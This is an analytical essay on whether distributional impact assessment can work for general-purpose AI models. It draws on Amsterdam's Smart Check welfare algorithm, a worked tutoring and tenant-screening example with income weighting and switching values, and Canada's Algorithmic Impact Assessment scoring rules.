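# Can distributional impact assessment work for general-purpose AI models?

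## What impact assessments ask, and what a general-purpose model leaves unanswered

A distributional impact assessment is a study of who gains and who loses from a decision. It reports effects separately for different groups, such as women and men, or citizens and migrants, whereas an ordinary assessment may give only a total. Impact assessment developed around projects that change the natural environment, then spread to human rights, privacy and public budgets. More recently, researchers and lawmakers have applied it to software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many tasks and that other organisations build into their own products.

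In 2023, Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a tool that scored each application for welfare benefits on 15 pieces of data, covering matters such as income, assets and housing, and marked the high scorers for investigation. According to the tool's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, but an agency that buys such a tool is in much the same position. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) designed an early procedure for such buyers, which starts with a review before the purchase.

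When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, the model had no intended purpose, as Boine and Rolnick (2023) point out in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, yet the EU was about to base its AI law on that concept. A language model's many customers supply its purposes. The headline of TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* gives the scale for one company. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Anthropic, a rival, has 11,900 customers above the $100,000 mark. No single question like "should we investigate this applicant?" covers what all those firms do.

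### The facts an assessor starts from

The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), a professional body, defines an impact as the difference between what would happen with an action and what would happen without it. To apply this definition, an assessor has to know what the action is, whom it affects, what would happen without it, and what changes. The examples in IAIA's *General information* are policies, plans, programmes and projects, all of which somebody can describe before the decision is made.

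*Assembling Accountability* (2021), a study of impact assessment by the US research institute Data & Society, adds the issue of power. It says that assessments deal with what a system does, who can do something about it, and who ought to decide what the system may do. So the assessor also needs somebody who can change the plan. The table compares the two cases on these five facts.

| What the assessor needs | Amsterdam's welfare office | The provider of a general-purpose model |
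|---|---|---|
| The decision | Whether to investigate an application | Missing: the provider decides to release the model, and others choose its uses |
| The affected people | Everyone who applies for welfare in the city | Mostly missing: the provider knows its customers, not the people those customers deal with |
| The situation without the system | Caseworkers picking out applications by hand | Missing: it differs with every use |
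| The effects | Needless investigations, and wrongful payments caught or missed | Mostly missing: the provider has test results for the model, not outcomes for people |
| Someone able to change the plan | The city | Partly present: the provider can alter or restrict the model, but not a customer's procedures |

Amsterdam had everything in the middle column, but its forecast was still wrong. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the city's code and results and analysed them in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city first tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than citizens. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly investigated women more often than men. After the city adjusted the training data, the gap between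 nationalities shrank, and officials piloted the model on live applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. In November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the project.

Knowing the application does not, then, guarantee a good prediction, but it did let the city notice the failure and act on it. It also helped the city choose a sensible measure of fairness, which was difficult because different measures gave different answers about which group was treated worse. The first version of the model flagged 44 percent of non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, against 26 percent of such Dutch applicants. Yet among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 40 percent of the Dutch and 33 percent of the non-Dutch. Amsterdam chose to measure the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because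 officials knew that a flag led to demands for bank statements, summonses to meetings, and even home visits. The provider of a general-purpose model does not know what a wrong answer will lead to, so it has no comparable reason to prefer one measure over another.

The pilot also shows how easily a city can lose the comparison with "no system". Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could no longer compare Smart Check with the caseworkers' own selection once Smart Check had fully replaced it.

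### From model to system to deployment

A general-purpose model reaches people through a chain of organisations. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), the Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model", gives the standard early description of this chain. The chain has five stages: people create data, somebody selects and cleans it, a developer trains a model on it, somebody adapts the model to a task, and an organisation puts the result to use. People supply the data at the start and receive the benefits and harms at the end.

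An AI system is a product or tool built on one or more models. The provider is the organisation that develops a model or a system and makes it available, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work.

The job site Indeed, for example, uses OpenAI's models in a feature called Invite to Apply. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has over a million business customers using ChatGPT*, OpenAI presents the feature as a success that raised applications by 20 percent and hires by 13 percent. These totals don't show whether older applicants or recent migrants got their share of the extra hires, and Indeed is much better placed than OpenAI to find out.

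Real chains are often longer or more complicated than this one. Some firms specialise in fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Others only connect finished models to other software. OpenAI's *1 million businesses putting AI to work* describes companies such as Zillow and Spotify plugging their own apps into ChatGPT. OpenAI then provides the model and also runs the product in which the other firm's service appears. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate the ethics of AI systems, gives this spread of components across many organisations as one reason general-purpose models are harder to assess.

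The people a model ultimately affects are often not its users. A job applicant rejected by an employer's screening tool has no account with the model's provider and may not know that a model read her CV, so a customer survey will not reach her. Nor will it reach people whose benefit claims a welfare office assesses with a model. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports on a study that asked benefit recipients about AI in welfare decisions. Offering them a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of the idea. The study measured attitudes rather than outcomes, but a provider that consulted only the welfare office would miss these objections.

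Providers sometimes accept that these people count, but it is hard to know who they are. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary filing made in October for a proposed public sale of shares, states that Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of "those materially affected by our conduct".

In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues called foundation models "unfinished intermediate objects" that an entirely different organisation may adapt for purposes nobody foresaw. They concluded that one cannot fully assess a model's harms without recognising how people will deploy it. Since many developers see only the training stage, the researchers proposed that developers run tests that stand in for a representative set of later uses, and publish the results much as a manufacturer publishes a data sheet for a metal or a plastic. But nobody can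 tell whether the tests are representative without knowing roughly what the later uses will be.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that regulators should look mainly at uses and consequences. The developer of a single-task tool usually knows its final use and often works on it with the customer. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know how or why anyone will fine-tune it. Without a specific setting, the paper argues, only technical properties such as model size are left to assess, and these are poor guides to harm.

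However, there is good reason not to leave everything to deployers. Every product built on a model can inherit its flaws, as Bommasani and colleagues stress, and a provider can fix in the model what thousands of deployers would otherwise each have to discover. Even Wang and colleagues reject the idea that providers should escape responsibility, because providers keep control of the core components and hold great market power. The two groups therefore disagree less about whether providers should act than about how much an assessment of the model alone can reveal.

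### Kinds of harm and benefit

Many lists of what can go wrong already exist. For *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories, covering individuals, society and the living environment. Assessors can use such an inventory to decide where to look, but it cannot show how large a harm is in a particular deployment or which group bears it.

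Several kinds of effect matter most when comparing groups. One is allocative harm, which is losing out when something scarce is distributed, as when a lender's software turns down an applicant who would have repaid. Another is getting worse service from the same product. Data & Society cites people who could not enter their own apartment building because a face-recognition system was less accurate for their group. A third is being demeaned or misrepresented, usually called representational harm. A story-writing tool that keeps casting members of one ethnic group as criminals does this even if nobody loses a job or a loan because of it.

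The fourth kind is a gain in time, income or knowledge. A shopkeeper who gets a contract explained in plain language in five minutes has gained time and knowledge, and perhaps saved a lawyer's fee. OpenAI's *One in a million customers* reports that 75 percent of the customers the company asked were completing tasks they had never been able to do before. OpenAI has an interest in that answer, and it asked only existing customers. But an assessment that left out such gains would be one-sided. It would also miss a form of inequality, since some groups may take up a useful tool much faster than others.

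Two cautions from Data & Society apply to all of these. First, an impact is what an assessor measures, which is not the same as the harm. With hiring software, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that a woman unfairly misses out on the job. Second, software can do harm even when it works exactly as intended. Perfectly accurate face recognition can still scare people away from a demonstration, which no accuracy test will detect.

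### Three ways for a use to be unknown

"Unknown use" can mean three different things, and each calls for its own remedy.

Some uses of a general-purpose model are unforeseen. GPT-3 could take on a new task from just a description in ordinary language, an ability that, according to Bommasani and colleagues, nobody had specifically trained it for or anticipated. An assessor who had listed the model's likely uses before anyone noticed that ability would have missed any that depended on it. Consulting more widely before release can make such a list longer, but not complete. Monitoring after release helps, as does the provider keeping the power to change or restrict the model when something unexpected turns up.

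Other uses, such as asking a chatbot about a tax return, are easy to foresee, and only their frequency is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that the chatbot gets 2 in 100 tax questions wrong for native speakers of a language and 6 in 100 for everyone else. If a thousand non-native speakers ask one question each, the gap means 40 extra wrong answers; if ten million ask, it means 400,000. To estimate the harm, someone has to count how many such questions non-native speakers ask.

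*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that people could in theory use these models almost anywhere, but in practice use them in more specific patterns that can be measured. It suggests that companies that host models for download or run them for customers should regularly publish adoption figures. This would help most with open models, which anyone can download and whose developers may find it hard to track how they are used. Disclosure was still poor when the report came out. Downstream impact was the lowest-scoring area in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of developers' openness, with an average score of 15 percent.

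Finally, a deployer may know what it does with a model while the provider has no idea. An employer that uses a language model to sort CVs knows which jobs it is filling, who applied and whom it turned away. Because the employer already has this information, forecasting and counting are not the remedy. Either the employer has to give the information to the provider, under a contract or a legal duty to report, or the provider has to tell the employer what it knows about the model's weaknesses and the employer has to do the assessment. The first option is difficult because a deployer may treat its uses as a trade secret, and the second because a small firm may have all the relevant facts but no staff who could test a model.

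A use can move from one of these conditions to another. When a firm first tries something new with a model, a use that nobody had thought of becomes one that only a deployer knows about. If the firm reports it and others copy it, the remaining unknowns are how many do so and which people they use it on.

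## Adding up gains and losses across groups when uses are uncertain

If an assessor knows how much of a model's activity goes to each use, and what each use does to a group of people, combining the two takes only multiplication and addition. For any group g:

expected effect on g = Σ (share of activity going to use u) × (effect of use u on g)

Σ means the sum over all uses, and the shares add up to 100 percent. The effect of a use is the average change for a member of the group if all the model's activity went to that use, compared with what would have happened without the model.

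A model's effects depend heavily on its use. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that produces offensive content 1 percent of the time. That rate might be acceptable in a general assistant but could do enough harm in a mental health service to rule the chatbot out.

The formula makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the same shares apply to every group, although one group may get most of the tutoring and another most of the screening. An assessor with good data would use separate shares for each group. The second is that harm is proportional to use, which can be badly wrong. If one landlord in ten screens tenants with a certain model, an applicant it wrongly scores low can try the other nine, but she may find nowhere to live if all ten use it.

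### Who could know each term

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) distinguishes unfairness at the level of the model, the system and society, and calls for disclosure of the context of use and the supply chain. The quantities needed to add up gains and losses are spread out in much the same way. The table uses tenant screening as an example.

| Term | The provider | The deployer (a letting agency) | Before release |
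|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activity that is screening | Partly, from its own records | Only its own volume | Nobody knows |
| Error rate for each group | Can test on sample applications | Can check against its own applicants | Partly known, from tests |
| Selection without the model | Doesn't know | Knows, if it kept records | The agency knows |
| Cost of a wrong refusal to the applicant | Doesn't know | Rarely knows, since it loses touch with her | Nobody knows for this model; older studies of housing may help |

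No single organisation can fill in every row. The first row is the hardest to fill in before release because customers choose the uses. After release, a provider that runs the model on its own computers can estimate actual usage shares.

### An invented example

Suppose a model has only two uses, tutoring and tenant screening, and affects two groups of equal size, A and B. Tutoring helps both groups, but helps A more. Screening gets members of A into flats slightly faster. But landlords who rely on it wrongly refuse many members of B, who then pay more for worse housing. The letter s stands for the share of activity that goes to screening. All the numbers are invented and are in pounds per person per month.

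| | All tutoring | All screening | A mixture, with screening at share s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | +10 | +2 | 10 − 8s |
| Group B | +6 | −20 | 6 − 26s |
| Total | +16 | −18 | 16 − 34s |

Group B breaks even when 26s equals 6, at a screening share of about 23 percent. Above that, B loses. The total stays positive until screening reaches 47 percent, so between those shares the model looks beneficial overall but leaves B worse off.

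Now suppose the provider knows only that s lies between 10 and 40 percent. B's result then runs from +3.4 to −4.4, so the provider can't tell whether the model helps or harms the group. The total runs from +12.6 to +2.4. An assessment that gave only the total would show a benefit at every share in the range, and its readers wouldn't learn that the model might harm B.

### Weighting by income

One way to make the total reflect B's losses is to give them a distributional weight, a multiplier that makes a gain or loss count for more when it falls on a worse-off group, because a pound matters more to a poorer person. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) presents weights as a way to make each recorded dollar represent the same amount of welfare, whoever receives it.

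The usual formula is:

weight = (median income ÷ group income)^η

The exponent η (eta), the elasticity of marginal utility, measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. If η is 0, an extra pound counts equally for everyone. If η is 1, it is worth twice as much to a person with half the income, and a higher η makes the difference larger.

If A's income is at the national median and B's is half of it, then with η = 1.3, A's weight is 1 and B's is 2 to the power of 1.3, or about 2.46. The weighted total turns negative at a screening share of about 34 percent, instead of 47 percent. At a share of 40 percent, weighting changes the total from a gain of 2.4 to a loss of 4.0.

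The figure of 1.3 comes from HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending and regulation. In the February 2026 text, the Treasury tells analysts to adjust household incomes for family size before calculating a weight, and to show the weighted and unweighted results side by side. It doesn't require weights for every proposal, and a description is enough where the effects on different groups are small.

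Economists don't agree on the exponent. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.3 and 1.5, but uses 1.0 for the related purpose of comparing present with future benefits. *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury by Freeman and Groom (2026), gives a plausible range of 1 to 1.5 and recommends 1.25 for both that comparison and the weights. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, but its announcement doesn't mention the exponent used in the weights.

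This hardly matters for the invented model. Across the range from 1 to 1.5, the share at which the weighted total turns negative moves only from 37 to 33 percent, while the provider knows s only to within a range of 30 percentage points.

The United States adopted weights and then dropped them within about 15 months. The weights were in Circular A-4, the manual that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues to agencies that analyse regulations. In April 2023, OMB proposed the first revision since 2003, and it kept the recommendations on weighting in the final version that November (Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The formula was the same as the British one, with an exponent of 1.4. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) notes that weights were one of several new options for agencies.

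An executive order in early 2025 directed OMB to revoke the new circular and reinstate the 2003 version, under which agencies describe distributional effects separately and have no official weights (White House, 2025). OMB's director then withdrew the companion manual for federal programmes, which had contained the same weights, and restored the 1992 text (Vought, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025).

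Critics of the weights included the George Washington University (GW) Regulatory Studies Center (2023), which argued that the weights look like science while "the value judgment is buried in the numbers", and that two sets of estimates would confuse the public. The first point is fair, but it also applies to a plain total. Counting every pound equally is a value judgement too, and a less visible one because no multiplier appears on the page. As for confusion, a reader who sees both totals for the invented model at 40 percent (+2.4 and −4.0) can tell that the verdict depends on how much B's losses should count, which neither total shows alone.

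*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* warns that weighting could lead analysts to value protection against death unequally. Analysts value safety partly by what people will pay for it, and richer people pay more. If that amount rises with income more slowly than the weight falls, preventing a death in a rich district counts for less than preventing one in a poor district. Few people who favour weights for money would want that result. An assessor who covers medical advice as well as tutoring would face this problem, and would do better to report deaths and injuries as numbers of people.

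The Treasury counts benefits to UK residents and compares each group's income with the UK median. The provider of a general-purpose model with customers all over the world has to decide whose median to use, a choice neither government faced. If it picks a rich country's, a group on a tenth of that income gets a weight of about 20, and small errors in the estimated effect on that group will outweigh everything else in the sum. If it uses each country's own median, a pound counts the same for a typical household in a poor country as in a rich one, which defeats the purpose of weighting.

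The provider also has to know the affected group's income. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth argues that weighting is feasible for many US federal agencies and nonprofit organisations, which may well be true, since they usually know whom their programmes reach. A letting agency may also know its applicants' incomes, since it can ask for them, but the company that trained the model never sees the answers.

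### Choosing without knowing the shares

A provider usually has options besides releasing a model or withholding it. Suppose it can also release the model but forbid tenant screening. Assume for now that the ban works perfectly, that the banned activity disappears, and that checking on customers leaves each group worse off by 1. In each pair of figures in the table, the left is for a screening share of 10 percent and the right is for 40 percent.

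| Option | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release for any use | +9.2 to +6.8 | +3.4 to −4.4 | +12.6 to +2.4 |
| Release, but ban screening | +8.0 to +5.0 | +4.4 to +2.6 | +12.4 to +7.6 |
| Don't release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest approach is to use only these bounds, without guessing at values between them. Releasing with a ban is better for both groups than not releasing at every share in the range, so the provider can rule out not releasing without any forecast. But the provider can't tell from the bounds whether unrestricted release helps B, and the bounds widen quickly as more terms become uncertain. If the effect of screening on B could be anything from −10 to −30, B's result under unrestricted release ranges from +4.4 to −8.4.

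A more cautious method, which decision theorists call a maximin rule, picks the option with the least bad worst-case result for the worst-off group. B's worst result is −4.4 if the model is released without the ban, +2.6 if it is released with the ban, and 0 if it is kept back, so the ban is the best option under this rule. If a ban were impossible, the best option would be to keep the model back, and both groups would then miss out on a real benefit if the true share turned out to be 10 percent.

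The verdict also depends on who sets the range. If the provider had put the upper limit at 20 percent, B's worst result from unrestricted release would be +0.8, and unrestricted release would rank above no release under the rule. A provider that wants to release its model therefore has a motive to set a narrow range. An opponent can widen the range until no general-purpose model would pass, because somebody can always imagine a use that is harmful enough.

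Assessors can instead build scenarios. In one, schools adopt the model and landlords ignore it, and the share is 10 percent. In another, a large property-software firm builds the model into its product, and the share reaches 40 percent. Unlike bare bounds, scenarios tie each number to a cause, so people can debate whether that cause is likely and watch for early signs of it.

If the provider assigns probabilities to the two scenarios, whether the model appears to help or harm B depends on those probabilities, for which the provider has little evidence. The sum is linear in s, so only the average share matters. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the average is 25 percent and B loses 0.5. If the schools scenario is twice as likely as the other, the average is 20 percent and B gains 0.8. HM Treasury describes estimating probabilities as "often challenging and subjective" and suggests using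 historical data. A new model has no history, although earlier models from the same provider may offer some guidance.

The most useful method for a general-purpose model is probably to ask which unknown would change the decision. The Treasury uses the term "switching value" for the value a key assumption would have to take before an option stopped being worthwhile. Together, the two groups lose 18 × s from screening, where s is its share of activity, and 2 from the ban. The ban is therefore worthwhile if s exceeds 2 ÷ 18, or about 11 percent. Nearly all of the range from 10 to 40 percent lies above that, so the provider can decide on the ban without finding out the true share.

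It does need to find out whether the ban would work. If the ban stops only half the screening, the switching value rises to 22 percent, well inside the range, and the decision becomes hard again. Money would be better spent on learning how many landlords would evade the ban than on finding a more exact exponent for the weights. The effect of screening on B deserves study too. Under unrestricted release, B can tolerate a screening share of up to 38 percent if that effect is −10, but only 17 percent if it is −30.

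Analysts can apply switching values even to uses that nobody has thought of. Suppose screening takes 10 percent of activity, tutoring 85 percent, and unforeseen uses the last 5 percent. Group B gains 3.1 from the uses on the list. The unforeseen uses would need an average effect of −62, three times as bad as screening, to cancel that gain. Nobody can rule this out, but people can discuss whether it is plausible. HM Treasury recommends a similar step for benefits that have no price. Analysts work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the proposal, then say whether that is likely.

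These calculations assume that the estimates are not too optimistic. The Treasury requires analysts to correct for optimism by raising estimated costs and lowering estimated benefits, based where possible on the errors in their organisation's past forecasts. Cutting both tutoring benefits by a fifth lowers B's break-even share from 23 to 19 percent. A provider that has never checked a forecast of this kind against the outcome has no record of past errors to base the size of the cut on.

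A provider can also reduce the need for forecasts by releasing the model to a limited number of customers, measuring how they use it, and then deciding whether to restrict it. The Treasury's manual covers this kind of flexibility under real options analysis. The approach works only while the provider can still restrict the model, an ability it largely gives up by publishing the model for anyone to download. Early customers may also differ from later ones. For example, schools might join a trial long before any letting agency does.

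### The objection from rights

Some people would reject adding up gains and losses across groups at all. In the example with a screening share of 40 percent, the total is positive because A's gain of 6.8 is larger than B's loss of 4.4, but the people who lose are not the people who gain. John Rawls raised this objection to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One person may sensibly accept a painful hour at the dentist for healthy teeth later, but it doesn't follow that a society may impose the pain on one person and give the benefit to another.

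The objection is strongest where the law already forbids the harm. A landlord who uses software to unlawfully turn a tenant away because of her ethnic group can't defend himself by pointing out that the same software helps other people's children with their homework. Weighting B's losses more heavily doesn't solve this, because a big enough gain for A will still outweigh them, whatever the weight.

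Defenders of the calculation can reply that an assessor doesn't have to add the groups together. The formula gives separate results for A and B, and the assessor can publish both without a total. Governments routinely do this. HM Treasury's *Impact on households* (2026), published with the October Budget, shows how decisions on tax, welfare and public services affect households across the income distribution. In *Advice on Guidance*, a review of the draft American circular, the economist Blomquist likewise favoured showing net benefits for each group so that decision-makers can weigh efficiency and distribution themselves. He wanted the main estimates to stay unweighted.

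This answers much of the objection, but not all of it, because B's result is itself a sum. At a screening share of 10 percent, B has a net gain of 3.4, since the pupils in the group gain more than the rejected tenants lose. But a tenant refused a flat because of her ethnicity does not benefit when a pupil in the same group gets better grades. To show her loss, the assessor has to report each use separately within each group, which here means four numbers instead of two. Even then, an average of −20 could mean a small loss for everybody or a disastrous one for a few, so the assessor also needs to say how many people landlords wrongly refused and what happened to them. Some assessors go further and rate each right separately, so that a gain in education cannot offset discrimination in housing.

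With this kind of reporting, the provider still has to decide whether and how to release the model. If it withholds the model, pupils in both groups lose their tutor, and if it releases the model without restrictions, some tenants lose their homes. But the provider has to defend its choice openly and can't justify it just by citing a positive total.

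## Assessment rules built around one known decision: Canada, Colorado and New York

The provider in the tutoring and tenant-screening example had to guess how much its customers would use the model for each task. Assessors don't have to make this guess under the rules in Canada, Colorado and New York City, because the duty to assess starts when an organisation uses software in a particular kind of decision about a person, such as whether she gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview.

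Canada's federal departments must complete a points-based online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they start using an automated decision system. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) lists the employment and transport agencies, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among the bodies that have assessed systems this way.

### How Canada turns answers into a level

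The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk. The answers carry points, which add up to a "raw impact score" of at most 169.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Example of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Whether the programme serves disadvantaged groups |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed and configured the software |
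| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether its workings are hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision it makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Use of personal information, and where the data come from |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, are about mitigation. Consultation accounts for 10 points, and the other 67 are for measures such as bias testing, audit trails and a way for people to challenge a decision. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points (62 points) can take 15 percent off its raw score. There is no partial reduction for earning fewer.

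The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I runs up to 25 percent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75, and Level IV from 76 up. A system with a raw score of 140 and 61 mitigation points keeps its score of 140, or 83 percent, which is Level IV. One more mitigation point lowers the score to 119, or 70 percent, which is Level III.

That one point matters because each level has its own duties. The table lists the main duties in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood in 2024. The government has since revised it.

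| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis by gender and other identity factors | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
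| Explanation | General, for common results | Individual, with each refusal | Individual, with each refusal | Individual, with each refusal |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

In the example, the 62nd mitigation point moves approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, to the department's most senior official.

The second row matters most for comparing groups. At Level I, the 2024 text did not require the analysis by gender and other identity factors. This is somewhat circular, since a department may need that analysis to discover that a system with mild average effects harms one group.

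### Scoring a system whose use nobody knows

Three of the six risk areas (the decision, its impact and the data) depend mainly on what the department does with the software. Together they carry 115 of the 169 points, or 68 percent. The split is approximate. Without knowing the system's use, an assessor can say who collected its training data, which is a question in the data area, but can't say whether the system will serve disadvantaged groups, which is a question in the project area. But an assessor who had only a general-purpose model, and no application, would have no basis for answering most of the questions that carry the points.

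The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. If the lowest-scoring options were all worth zero, a system with an unknown use could score at most 54 points, or 32 percent, which would keep it at Level II or below.

Some of the lowest answers scored above zero in an older version of the questionnaire, which had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, a completed form for a payroll assistant, shows one point for "little to no impact" on people's rights. So 54 is probably a little too low as a ceiling, but the conclusion about Level II very likely still holds. The score would exceed that level only if the lowest answers to the 37 questions on decision, impact and data added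 up to more than 30 points, and many of those answers were worth nothing on the older form.

Under this instruction, knowing less about a system can therefore lower its impact level. Suppose a system scores 27 points in the three other areas. If the assessor gives every unknown answer the lowest score, the system comes out at Level I, even allowing a dozen points for low answers that aren't zero. If she gives every unknown answer the highest score, it reaches 142 points, or 84 percent, which is Level IV. The accurate result would be "somewhere between Level I and Level IV", but the form doesn't allow a range.

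This probably causes few problems for the systems Canada had in mind. A department normally knows which benefit it is processing and can find out any answers it is missing. It also has to complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and again before launch, so it should be able to fill any gaps in the first version by the second. A model provider, by contrast, may know no more at launch about how a future customer will use the model than it did when training began.

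Canada has also begun to let officials acknowledge some unknowns. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes "unsure" options for whether the training data represent the people the programme serves and whether biases in the data could lead to discrimination. An official who picks either must explain why. The explanation at least leaves a written record of what the department didn't know, which a low score doesn't.

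### One model, in scope and out of it

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, whether a department needs an assessment for a language model depends on how it uses the model, regardless of the model's size or test results. A chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer deciding somebody's case is in scope and needs an assessment. Using the same model to summarise an unclassified news article for colleagues is out of scope and needs none.

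The technical task doesn't determine whether a system is in scope either. Scope depends on whether the output feeds into an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Summarising a client's file for an officer who will decide whether the client is eligible for a programme is therefore in scope, although the software does much the same thing when it summarises a news article. The system remains in scope even if a human makes the final decision.

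This is a sensible way to deal with a model that has thousands of possible uses. Nobody has to list them in advance, because each use gets its own assessment only when a department adopts it. The guide also requires a department to treat an existing system as new if it applies the system to a different population or service.

Departments may find it hard to notice when use of a general assistant comes under the directive. The directive doesn't cover staff who use the assistant for brainstorming and drafting. But if one of them pastes a disability claim into it and asks for a summary before deciding the claim, she has used AI in an administrative decision. Nobody has bought, modified or launched anything, so a project manager had no obvious occasion to open the questionnaire. The department would have to monitor how its staff use the assistant to catch such cases, or block client files from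 it.

The directive also gives the government little control over the company that made the model. Its 2024 text required a department that used proprietary software to obtain every released version and to keep the right to test it. A vendor can supply a conventional program on those terms, but a company that sells access to a model over the internet and keeps the model on its own computers seems unlikely to deliver each new version to a Canadian department.

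Departments avoid much of this by turning a general capability into a tool with one job. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Claim Summary Tool* describes software that scans applications for disability benefits, along with medical and service records, and produces a summary. An official who can approve the claim from the summary may do so without a full manual review. Otherwise, she must read the whole file before deciding. The department published its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for the tool in February 2026.

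Once the procedure is this specific, an assessor can reason about who might lose. Because a refusal requires a full reading of the file, a veteran whose summary leaves out an important injury should lose time rather than the benefit. The assessor would then ask whose records the software summarises badly, for instance because a doctor wrote them by hand, and how much longer those veterans wait. Veterans Affairs tested the tool by comparing decisions made with it and without it. To measure the extra wait, it would have to compare processing times for different kinds of file. The maker of the underlying software could hardly have thought to ask about this delay, because it results from the department's rule about refusals.

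### What one completed form counted

The published form for the payroll assistant shows the points for every answer. Public Services and Procurement Canada designed the assistant to help clear a backlog of pay cases caused by Phoenix, the federal payroll system. The prototype started with cases that were more than 365 days old and involved employees who had temporarily taken on a higher-paid job. It compares an employee's data with pay rules and collective agreements, then writes a summary with recommendations for a compensation agent, who decides the case.

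The form gives a raw score of 54, a mitigation score of 38, and a final score of 46 after the 15 percent reduction, which made the assistant a Level II system. Adding up the individual answers shows where the 54 came from:

| Part of the form | Points |
|---|---|
| Data | 31 |
| Impact | 15 |
| Project | 8 |
| Algorithm | 0 |

Within the data section, the department got 12 points for using several data sources, taking input from a connected device and linking to other IT systems. The four questions about effects on people's rights, equality, health and economic interests together added only 5. A link to another IT system added 4 points, compared with 3 for having particularly vulnerable clients. There may be good security reasons for giving the IT link 4 points, but the total score does not measure harm to people, still less how that harm is spread between them.

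Some of the 5 points are odd too. The department reported a "moderate" impact on health and well-being, explaining that agents would have less repetitive work and less stress. So a benefit to staff added two points to the risk score. For economic interests, it chose "little to no impact" and wrote about efficiency and savings. But the cases involved employees with pay problems more than a year old, and if an agent follows bad advice, an employee gets the wrong pay. The department responded to this risk by saying that agents check the advice and can correct a wrong transaction later. It also answered "no" when asked whether clients would have a recourse process to challenge a decision.

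As Data & Society argues, assessors partly construct impacts through choices like these. Its study identifies ten components shared by all existing forms of impact assessment, including who the assessors are, which method they use, whether the public can take part and what counts as an impact. Changing any of these may change the list of impacts. If a union representing the unpaid employees had filled in the payroll form, it might well have chosen a higher score for economic interests without disputing any facts about the software.

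That doesn't necessarily make the exercise arbitrary. If agents follow wrong advice, employees get the wrong pay, however the department fills in the form. And because the department published its answers, outsiders can recalculate the score and object to particular answers, which they couldn't do if they saw only "Level II".

Gains get less attention than risks on the form. The department reported in a text box that agents had spent 22 percent less time on each case, which would benefit employees if they got their money sooner, but this answer did not affect the score. In March 2026 the same department published an assessment of a related tool, which searches pay policies for compensation advisers. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) again presents faster and more accurate pay as the purpose. A distributional assessment would also identify which employees' cases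 get faster, since a tool that handles only simple cases could leave people with complicated careers waiting longest.

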